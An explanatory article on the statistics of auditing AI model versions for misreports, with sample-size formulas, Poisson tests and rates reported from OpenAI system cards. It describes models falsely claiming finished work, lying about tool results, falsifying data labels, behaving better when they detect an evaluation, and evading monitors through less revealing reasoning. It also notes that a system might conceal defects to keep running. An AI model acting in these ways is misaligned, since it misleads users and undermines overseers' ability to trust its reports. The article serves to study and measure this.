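# How many audits it takes to tell a more honest AI model version from a less honest one when misreports are rare

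## What is a misreport record, and what must it decide?

AI language models do work for people and then describe what they did. Most of these descriptions are accurate, but sometimes a model claims to have run a test it never ran, or presents a half-finished task as complete. Developers and outside auditors can check a sample of a model's work and count these misreports, and people can use the counts as evidence when choosing between two models. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how many interactions were checked, because misreports are rare enough that a small sample may contain none.

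### Misreports, versions and records

A *misreport* is a statement by a model that misrepresents what it did, found or knows. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 categories of behaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Several are clear misreports, such as claiming to have completed a task without doing so, misstating what a software tool returned, or telling the user that it is working in the background when it is not. Another, called "calculator hacking", is using the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Other categories, such as harassment, are harmful but don't misrepresent anything about the model's work. Plain mistakes are not misreports either. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date has made a mistake, but it misreports if it presents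 the date as true while its own reasoning indicates that the date is false.

A *version* is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, together with its settings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its developer documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that an updated version gets a new name. It also notes that some older names are aliases for the most recent snapshot, and that the systems around the weights, such as a safety classifier, can change while the name stays the same. A count filed under an alias can therefore mix two versions, and a count filed under any name can span changes to the surrounding systems.

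An *audited interaction* is one response or task that a person, a program or another model has checked for a misreport. A version's *record* is the number of misreports detected together with the number of interactions audited. Both numbers are necessary because three misreports in 500 interactions is a very different record from three in 50,000. The *base rate* is the share of all the version's interactions that contain a misreport, which nobody observes directly. Williams and colleagues estimate such rates as K/N, where N is the number of responses they sampled and K is the number that a language model grader labelled with the behaviour in question. This estimate varies by chance from sample to sample, whereas the base rate is fixed by the version and the work it does.

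### Selection, not deterrence

A record of a person's dishonesty warns others and gives that person a reason to behave. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the second effect with an agent that repeatedly compares the future income from a good reputation with the one-off gain from cheating and then starting again from a worse position. Reputation keeps the agent honest when the future income is worth more.

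The mechanism needs something that makes this comparison and acts on it. A version with fixed weights is a fixed *policy*, a rule that maps each input to probabilities over responses. Recording a misreport doesn't change that rule, so the same request is as likely to produce a misreport after the hundredth detected misreport as before the first. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) places the response with people around the system, who investigate an incident and then alter the model or its deployment, or shut it down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) claims more cautiously that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on an AI agent's next act.

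*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view of AI agents in general. It argues that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, so they will also respond to liability, seizure of assets and damage to their reputation, provided that the consequence affects their goals and that they learn of it while they operate. The disagreement depends on whether those two conditions are met. If a developer writes into a model's standing instructions that misreports lead to retirement, the model may well misreport less. But that changes the settings, so under the definition above the result is a new version that needs its own record. An audit record that stays in the developer's files and never enters the model's input does not meet the conditions. DeBardeleben also gives a reason not to want deterrence here. A system with a strong interest in its own continuation might conceal defects to keep its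 authority, which would make misreports harder for auditors to find and the record less useful.

That leaves selection, which Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes from sanctioning by contrasting "selecting good types" with "sanctioning poor performance". Voters can remove an incumbent to put pressure on the next one, or because a bad term makes another bad term likely. Only the second reason applies to a fixed version. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) defines reputation as an updated belief about an agent's type, a trait that a client cannot see directly. For a model version, that trait is its base rate.

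People can act on that belief in several ways. A developer can retire the version; under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. An operator who runs several versions at once can send less work to those with worse records. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which agents with low scores are less likely to be selected for high-value transactions. A developer can also use the record to decide what to train next.

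A case from September 2026 combines two of these. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the planned release after tests in which the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also acted beyond the scope of its tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company plans to look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. Shelving the release changed which version the public will use, and perhaps how the next one will behave, but it did not change the tested version. How far misreporting falls after such a choice depends on how well the records rank the candidates.

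### Two versions, 1,000 audits each

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model. The worse one misreports once in 1,000 interactions, a base rate of 0.1%, and the better one once in 2,000, or 0.05%. The *rate ratio*, the worse version's base rate divided by the better version's, is 2. Both rates lie within the range that Williams and colleagues measured for different kinds of misreport in ChatGPT. For simplicity, suppose for now that an audit catches every misreport and never flags honest work.

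An auditor checks 1,000 interactions of each version. On average, the worse version produces 1 misreport and the better one 0.5, but with counts this small, chance dominates the results. The probability that the worse version produces no misreports is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. For the better version, it is about 61%. The product of these probabilities is about 22%, which is the share of such audits in which both records contain no misreports.

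Across all combinations of counts, 2,000 audits show more misreports for the worse version only about 47% of the time, even though it misreports twice as often as the better one. The two versions tie 35% of the time, and the better version shows more misreports in the remaining 18%. A developer who retires whichever version has the higher count would therefore retire the wrong one nearly one time in five. About one time in three, the counts would be tied and give the developer no basis for choosing.

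### False positives and power

A *false positive* is a verdict that two versions differ when their base rates are equal. This is different from a false alarm, in which an audit wrongly flags one honest interaction. The *significance level* of a test is the highest risk of a false positive that the user will accept. By convention it is 5%, so about five of every 100 comparisons between equally honest versions would wrongly find a difference. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the usual allowance for missed differences as 20%, which means 80% power.

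If the two versions had equal base rates and the auditor checked equally many interactions of each, every misreport found would be as likely to come from one version as from the other, like a fair coin toss. Five misreports would then all come from the same version one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is too often for significance at the 5% level. Six would all come from the same version one time in 32, or about 3%. The smallest number of misreports that can yield a significant result is therefore six, all from one version. With 1,000 audits, the worse version produces one misreport on average and has a less than 0.1% chance of producing six or more, so the power of the comparison is also below 0.1%.

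An auditor who ran it would almost certainly report "no significant difference", and readers might conclude that the versions are equally honest. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that inference among common errors. A non-significant result shows only that the data would not be unusual if there were no difference. The same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well, including, here, a rate ratio of 2.

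The pairing of 5% with 80% has no deep justification. *TIMESS a power analysis tool*, a paper on mosquito surveys, credits it to the psychologist Jacob Cohen and notes that he set it for psychological studies, where the risks are different. *Current sample size conventions* makes the more fundamental objection that no real boundary separates adequate samples from inadequate ones, at 80% power or any other level. Both objections apply to AI models. Users lose whatever a good version did well if it is retired by mistake, and they are exposed to undetected misreports if a bad one is kept. The relative severity of these harms may not match the balance that suited psychology. The convention is still useful for comparing sample sizes across studies.

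### Three questions

Someone with records for two versions may want to know whether the versions differ, which is worse, or whether one version's rate is below some limit. The amount of data needed varies between these questions, sometimes by a large factor.

An outside auditor who intends to publish a finding must decide whether the versions differ. The auditor needs a significance level to guard against mistaking chance for a real difference. The auditor must also choose in advance the smallest difference worth detecting, since no finite number of audits can detect every difference, however slight. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) traces this idea in the statistics of choosing among alternatives to Bechhofer in 1954, who called this smallest difference the "indifference zone" parameter.

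A developer who must ship one of two versions only needs to know which is worse. The developer cannot withhold a verdict, and if the versions are equal, either choice is fine, so there is no false positive to guard against. Medical researchers call this approach "pick the winner". *A randomised phase II trial of docetaxel vs docetaxel and irinotecan* compared two treatments for lung cancer. With 53 patients in each group, it had a 90% chance of selecting the better treatment if about 15% of patients responded to one and at least 25% to the other. A conventional test for the same difference, at 5% significance and 80% power, would need roughly 250 patients in each group. According to the trial's own description, the smaller design cannot test whether the treatments are equal. It selects the treatment with the higher response rate, provided that rate is at least 15%, even if the lead is not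 statistically significant, so selection is weak evidence that the treatment is better.

Asking whether a rate is below some limit involves only one version. Williams and colleagues did this when they asked whether any new kind of misaligned behaviour had appeared in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. In their sample of about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. If no new kind of behaviour appeared ten times, they could therefore conclude that none was that common, assuming that their audit would notice anything that occurred ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to look for. Showing that a rate is below a very low limit takes a lot of data. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes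 hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

To compare the three questions on one scale, suppose the auditor in the running example checks 10,000 interactions of each version, ten times as many as before. The expected misreport counts are then 10 and 5.

| Question | How the auditor answers it | Chance of reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the versions differ? | Tests for a difference at 5% significance | about 18% |
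| Which version is worse? | Picks the one with more misreports | about 88% |
| Is the better version's rate below 1 in 1,000? | Tests against the limit at 5% significance, which requires four misreports or fewer | about 44% |

The chance of confirming that the better version meets the limit is sensitive to where the limit is set. Tightening the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, closer to that version's true rate of 1 in 2,000, lowers the chance to about 12%. The other two figures come from the same 20,000 audits. Those audits give the developer good reason to ship the version with the lower count, but usually no basis for announcing that the audit has established a difference.

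## How often do deployed models misreport?

The most detailed published estimates come from the ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. In the two most recent versions they studied, the most common kind of misreport appeared in about one response in 300 and the rarest in about one in 12,000. But a version's measured rate can change more than a hundredfold depending on how misbehaviour is defined, so interpreting any of these figures requires knowing the method used to measure it.

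### From conversations to rates

The researchers wanted to forecast, before a new version's release, how it would behave. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with an older version and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new version wrote the next response, and graders checked it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses flagged was the forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new version to check the forecast. The rates given below for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from real conversations, so errors in the forecasts, some of them large, do not affect them.

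Every grader is GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a fixed prompt that describes one category. It labels only the last response in a conversation. Because the researchers sample individual messages, early and late responses are equally likely to be labeled, and the result is a rate per response, or per *turn*. The risk over a whole conversation is higher. If a version falsely claims to have completed a task in 0.26% of its turns, and the risk is the same in every turn, about 2.6% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one such claim.

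For the honesty categories, the grader also reads the version's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. This reasoning can be the only evidence that distinguishes a misreport from an honest mistake, because the final answer may look the same in both cases. But the measured rate then depends on how much the reasoning reveals, so a new version whose reasoning revealed less would have a lower rate without being more honest.

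The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four successive versions, all of them "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

| Version | Sampling window | Length | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 97 days | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 28 days | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 52 days | about 200,000 |
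| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 15 days | about 700,000 |

According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, the researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and removed identifying information first. They also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations and any conversation with a file attached. The sample contains nothing from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. The ChatGPT rates therefore do not show how often models falsely claim to have finished a task in this excluded work, where such a claim may do the most damage because a programmer or another program acts on it.

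### Rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

The table gives the number of turns per 100,000 in which the graders found each kind of misreport. On this scale, the two versions in the running example have rates of 100 and 50.

| Category | Definition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents information as true although its chain of thought indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 322.3 | 1.2 |
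| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1.01 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 | 1.01 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result and attributes it to a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Claiming real-world experience | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 | 1.4 (GPT-5.2 worse) |
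| Claiming background work | Tells the user that it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 | 1.9 (GPT-5.2 worse) |
| Calculator hacking | Does arithmetic with the browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search | 11.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 |

Even the rarest of these is well above one in 200,000 messages, the lowest rate that OpenAI says its simulations can measure.

GPT-5.4 has the higher rate in five categories and GPT-5.2 in two, but two of the five differences are tiny. The rates of misrepresented work completion differ by about 3 per 100,000, which is less than the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of the GPT-5.2 estimate alone, about 11 per 100,000 with 200,000 conversations. The tripling of misreports about tools is far too large to be due to chance. Whether GPT-5.4 is less honest than GPT-5.2 therefore depends on which kinds of misreport one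 counts and how heavily.

One response can fall into several categories, so adding up their rates would not give an overall rate. For GPT-5.4, the share of turns with at least one of these misreports must lie between 0.32%, the rate of the most common kind, and 1.11%, the sum of all seven. For GPT-5.2, the range is 0.27% to 0.91%. If the categories never overlapped, GPT-5.4's overall rate would be 1.2 times GPT-5.2's. Pooling all seven kinds could therefore make the two versions look much more alike than counting only misreports about tools would.

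Williams and colleagues first mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, then discovered during their analysis that the correct figure was 267.7. With the wrong number, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to fabricate facts more than four times as often as GPT-5.2, when the true ratio was 1.2.

### Newer versions

A record of one version's behaviour soon goes out of date because new versions are released often. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, a new version in this line arrived about every nine weeks on average. The GPT-5.2 sampling window opened 29 days after the one for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that version, appeared on 5 March, and cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra followed in April, July and September. A developer deciding whether to release a version has no record of its behaviour in public use, which is why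 the newer cards rely on simulation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on representative ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 had higher rates of some kinds of misreport than GPT-5.4 and lower rates of others. The estimate for fabricated facts went up, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms in this category, perhaps more for one version than the other.

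For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family, on ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment. Sol misrepresented work completion about 30% less often and concealed uncertainty 10% less often (rate ratios of about 1.4 and 1.1). Calculator hacking, which had first appeared with GPT-5.1, did not occur. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so one of the apparent changes could easily be a false positive. OpenAI also discounted an increase in fabricated facts, partly because the grader for that category is known to flag too many honest responses.

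The most recent figures cover coding work, which the ChatGPT study left out. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers took 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff and had Sol and Astra each redo the final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

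| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 1.4 |
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 2.1 |

These flags cover unauthorised actions as well as misreports. Some of the fall in flags could come from poorer detection rather than better behaviour. The monitor relies on the chain of thought to judge misalignment, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

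### Definition, grader and population

A model version's base rate of misreporting also depends on the definition of misreporting, the grader that applies it, and the population of interactions, so the rate can change even if the weights stay the same.

In the coding simulation, the misreport rate depended heavily on the definition. The same monitor, on the same tasks, flagged Astra more than 200 times as often at severity 1 or 2 as at severity 3 or above. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples of low-severity behaviour. A record of only severe cases would probably omit most misreports, although it might capture the ones users mind most.

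A new grader can create an apparent trend. In April 2026, OpenAI reported severity-3 flags on 0.01% of internal coding tasks for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The September figure for Sol, at severity 3 or above, is more than 13 times as high. Part of that increase may well be real, because OpenAI found in July that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. But OpenAI also cautioned that severity levels were not directly comparable between cards, and by September it had expanded the monitor from 6 categories of misalignment to 11. The two published rates are therefore not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from Sol's behavior.

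A version's misreport rate depends partly on what users ask it to do, because some misreports can occur only in certain situations. A version cannot misstate a tool's output unless it has a tool to use, so more requests that call for web searches could raise the rate of misreports about tools with no change in the version. That could in principle explain why GPT-5.4's rate was three times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues' simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from GPT-5.2's users, is a partial check on this explanation. GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools in the simulation was 198.2 per 100,000, almost as high as the 206.8 they later measured in real use, so most of the increase probably came from the version itself and not from a change in what users asked.

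Every rate given so far comes from OpenAI's measurements of its own models. Outside auditors cannot repeat these measurements because they can't see the private conversations or the full chains of thought. They could run their own comparison, but its rates would come from a different population and usually a different grader.

### Tests built to provoke deception

Many published deception rates are far higher than the rates in ChatGPT traffic, because they come from situations that researchers chose because they tend to produce deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 Thinking with o3, the company's previous leading reasoning model, in three such tests. In the coding test, each task contains an obstacle the model cannot remove, such as missing network access. In the browsing test, OpenAI disabled the web tools or made them return errors. In the image test, OpenAI removed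 the images but kept the questions about them.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with an unresolvable obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |

In representative conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a ratio of 2.3. The rates and the gap between the versions were smaller than in any of the three tests.

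A hypothetical calculation shows why the gap can shrink. Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain an obstacle like those in the coding test, and that both versions misreport on these tasks as often as they did in the test. The obstacles then add 0.17 percentage points to GPT-5 Thinking's base rate and 0.47 to o3's. If each version also misreports in another 1% of interactions for unrelated reasons, the base rates are 1.17% and 1.47%. The ratio of o3's rate to GPT-5 Thinking's is then less than 1.3, down from 2.8 in the test. GPT-5 Thinking may also have had an advantage in the tests because OpenAI had trained it on the same kinds of impossible task and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish.

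Provoked and ordinary behaviour differ even more for Sol and Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. When a task called for a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions it normally uses to discourage such behaviour, and it does not expect the coding test's rates to match those in production. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluates models for deception, found a much larger difference in a simulated research task. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate ratio of more than 200. In the simulated coding work, their ratio was 1.4 or 2.1, depending on severity.

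A developer who had only the results of provoked tests could therefore badly overestimate how much users would gain from replacing Sol with Astra. The tests do show how a version behaves in situations that are rare in ordinary traffic, and some of those situations may be important enough to test separately. But to estimate a base rate from the results, the developer would also need to know how often users encounter each situation.

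Provoked tests can also make a version look too honest. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify interactions as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a version behaves better when its input looks like a test, its misreport rate in the test will understate its rate in use. Apollo Research had this concern about Astra, whose chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

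## How many audits separate two versions if every misreport is caught?

In the running example, an auditor needs to check about 47,000 interactions of each version. That gives an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, at the 5% level, between a version that misreports once in 1,000 interactions and one that misreports once in 2,000. The calculation still assumes that an audit catches every misreport and never flags honest work, and also that both versions do the same kind of work and the auditor fixes the number of audits in advance.

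### From two rates to a sample size

Write p₁ for the worse version's base rate, p₂ for the better version's, and n for the number of audits of each. Score every audited interaction 1 if it contains a misreport and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of such a score, its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). A recorded rate is the average of n scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Because the two records come from separate samples, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference between the recorded rates is

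SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Unless the counts are very small, the recorded difference follows roughly a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true difference. If the two versions were equally honest, it would land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. That makes 1.96 standard errors the bar for significance. To clear the bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to sit 0.84 standard errors above it, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

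n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The squared constant is about 7.85 (slightly more than 2.8², because 1.96 and 0.84 are rounded). In the running example, the bracket is 0.000999 + 0.00049975 = 0.00149875, and the squared difference is 0.0005² = 0.00000025. Their ratio is 5,995, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 47,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) provides an independent check. Kaur calculated that detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%, with the same power and significance level, takes 4,670 prompts per model. This is a tenth of the audits needed in the running example, because the rate ratio is the same and the harmful outputs are ten times as common as the misreports.

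The number of audits needed depends on the chosen power and the type of test. Raising the power to 90% increases it to about 63,000 of each version. At the original power, a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, lowers it to about 37,000, but the auditor must name the suspected worse version before seeing any data. A developer who only has to choose a version needs far fewer. After about 16,000 audits of each, the version with more misreports found is the worse one 95% of the time, and after 47,000 this rises to more than 99%.

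The formula also assumes that interactions are independent. If an auditor takes ten responses from each conversation, and a model that has misreported once in a conversation is likely to do it again, the ten responses carry less information than ten from separate conversations. Kaur discusses the same problem for prompts written from shared templates. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the running example needs about 89,000 audits of each version. Sampling turns at random from a very large pool of conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, should largely avoid this problem.

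### The number of misreports sets the power

When misreports are rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the formula shortens to n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)². Multiplying both sides by p₁ turns the left side into n × p₁, which is the number of misreports to expect from the worse version. With R for the rate ratio, the right side becomes

n × p₁ ≈ 7.85 × R(R + 1)/(R − 1)²

For a given ratio between the two versions' misreport rates, the auditor needs to see the same number of misreports whether they turn up in 5,000 interactions or 5 million.

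| Rate ratio | Misreports expected from the worse version | From the better version | Audits of each if the worse rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 47 | 24 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 470,000 |
| 1.5 | 118 | 78 | 12,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.2 | 518 | 432 | 51,000 | 520,000 | 5.2 million |

A misreport that is ten times rarer needs ten times the audits. A smaller gap between the versions also sharply increases the number needed, because (R − 1)² shrinks quickly as R approaches 1. Detecting a version that misreports 20% more often than the other takes eleven times as many audits as detecting one that misreports twice as often.

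Sample sizes that work well for common behaviour can therefore be far too small here. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses the same formula to plan a comparison of success rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, and calculates that detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 runs per condition. In the running example, the combined variance is about 330 times smaller, but the difference is 100 times smaller. Because the formula divides the variance by the square of the difference, the required sample is about 30 times as large.

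*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out with tools. It used about 252 runs for each model and condition, which it reports was enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points. The two versions in the running example differ by 0.05 percentage points, and 252 interactions with the worse one would contain an average of 0.25 misreports.

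Standard safety tests are often too small to detect differences even in behaviour more common than misreporting. Kaur simulated how often eight test suites would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detection, or power, ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. At the running example's base rates, the larger suite would yield about two misreports from the worse version and one from the better, and its power would be below 1%.

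### Hospitals with too few operations

Researchers who measure hospital quality faced the same shortage of events two decades ago. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had proposed death rates after seven operations as quality indicators. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) asked whether hospitals perform these operations often enough for the death rates to reveal poor care. They took average death rates and hospital caseloads from the 2000 Nationwide Inpatient Sample, a database of US hospital stays, and defined poor performance as twice the average death rate. For each operation, they calculated the smallest caseload needed to reliably detect a hospital performing this poorly, then counted the hospitals that reached that caseload in three years.

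| Operation | Minimum caseload | Hospitals reaching it in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Removal of part of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Heart surgery on children | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Coronary bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

Most hospitals had enough cases only for coronary bypass. Pancreatic surgery is dangerous enough that 86 cases would be enough, but few hospitals see that many patients. Only 0.3% of hip replacement patients die, so a hospital would need thousands of cases to show that its death rate had doubled. Misreports in ordinary traffic are rare too, like deaths after hip replacement. The better version in the running example misreports at a sixth of that 0.3% rate.

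These caseloads are smaller than the two-version formula would give, because each hospital faces a national average that is known almost exactly, and only the hospital's own rate varies by chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' outputs, sets out a formula for this case, where p₀ is the known rate and p₁ the rate to detect:

n = ( 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)] + 0.84 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

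For a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645, the formula gives the published figures of 64 craniotomies and 2,668 hip replacements.

A developer with a very large record of one version can use the same shortcut. With a two-sided test, the running example needs about 20,000 audits of the worse version if the better version's rate is already known, or about 26,000 audits of the better version if the worse version's rate is known. A developer with millions of conversations can also keep sampling as long as it can pay for the checking, whereas a hospital can't operate on more patients to improve its statistics. An outside auditor, or a company whose product handles a few thousand tasks a month, is closer to the hospital's position.

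### The coin-flip test

The formula is for planning, and once the counts are in, the auditor can use an exact test that does not rely on a bell-curve approximation. Przyborowski and Wilenski published it in 1940, and the statistics guide *Poisson Probability* calls it the original test for comparing two counts. It generalises the reasoning that showed six misreports to none was the smallest significant result in the running example's first audit.

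Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. Suppose the auditor has found k misreports in total, from n₁ audits of one version and n₂ of the other. Given that total, each misreport comes from the first version with probability

n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

If the versions are equally honest, p₁ and p₂ cancel, leaving n₁/(n₁ + n₂). The auditor can therefore test for a difference without knowing how common misreports are, which nobody knows in advance. With equal auditing, the fraction is one half, and the p-value is the probability that k fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the misreports did, in either direction.

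Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, retell the original example, in which a buyer of clover seed worries about dodder, a weed. A 100-gram sample taken before shipping contained no dodder seeds, and one taken on arrival contained three. If the dodder rate had not changed, each of the three seeds would be equally likely to turn up in either sample, and all three would turn up in the same sample one time in four. The p-value is therefore 0.25, and the buyer has little ground for complaint.

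For two versions with equal auditing, these are the smallest counts that reach significance at the two-sided 5% level:

| Misreports by one version | Misreports the other needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 23 |
| 20 | 36 |

If one version has ten misreports, the other must have more than twice as many for an auditor to tell them apart; if one has 20, the other must have 1.8 times as many. An auditor who sees three misreports from one version and one from the other has an apparent rate ratio of 3 but almost no evidence that the versions differ.

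When both versions respond to the same prompts, the auditor can use a related test, which McNemar introduced in 1947 and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies to language models. The auditor sets aside every prompt on which both versions misreported or neither did, then checks whether the remaining misreports are split between the versions as evenly as coin flips would be, allowing for chance.

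The exact test usually has a false-positive risk below 5%, because counts are whole numbers and the auditor can rarely set the risk at exactly 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose an alternative, the E-test, which estimates a common rate from the data and calculates how often two samples with that rate would differ by at least as much as the observed ones, relative to their standard error. For the clover seeds, it gives a p-value of 0.088 instead of 0.25. In their calculations, its false-positive rate exceeded the nominal level only occasionally and by negligible amounts. The E-test also needs somewhat less data. To separate average counts of 1.5 and 0.5 per unit with 80% power in a one-sided test, it needs 12 units of each kind, while the exact test needs 14. For large counts, the two tests give nearly the same results.

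### Where the normal formula fails

Suppose an auditor finds four misreports from one version and none from the other. Under the normal approximation, the difference of 4 has an estimated standard error of √4, or 2. It is therefore 2 standard errors from zero, just past the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the exact p-value is 12.5%, because if the versions were equally honest, all four misreports would come from the same version one time in eight.

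The approximation also exaggerates the power of small audits. In the running example, it compares with the exact test as follows:

| Audits of each version | Expected misreports | Power by the normal formula | Power of the coin-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 and 0.5 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 and 5 | 25% | about 18% |
| 47,000 | 47 and 23.5 | 80% | about 77% |

The error is small once the counts reach the dozens. An auditor who wants to use the coin-flip test with a true power of 80% needs a little over 50,000 audits of each version. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found a similar shortfall in a published plan for comparing two aircraft components, one of which was expected to fail half as often as the other. An approximation had put the plan's power at 90%, but the exact figure was 88.9%, and reaching 90% took about 4% more flying hours.

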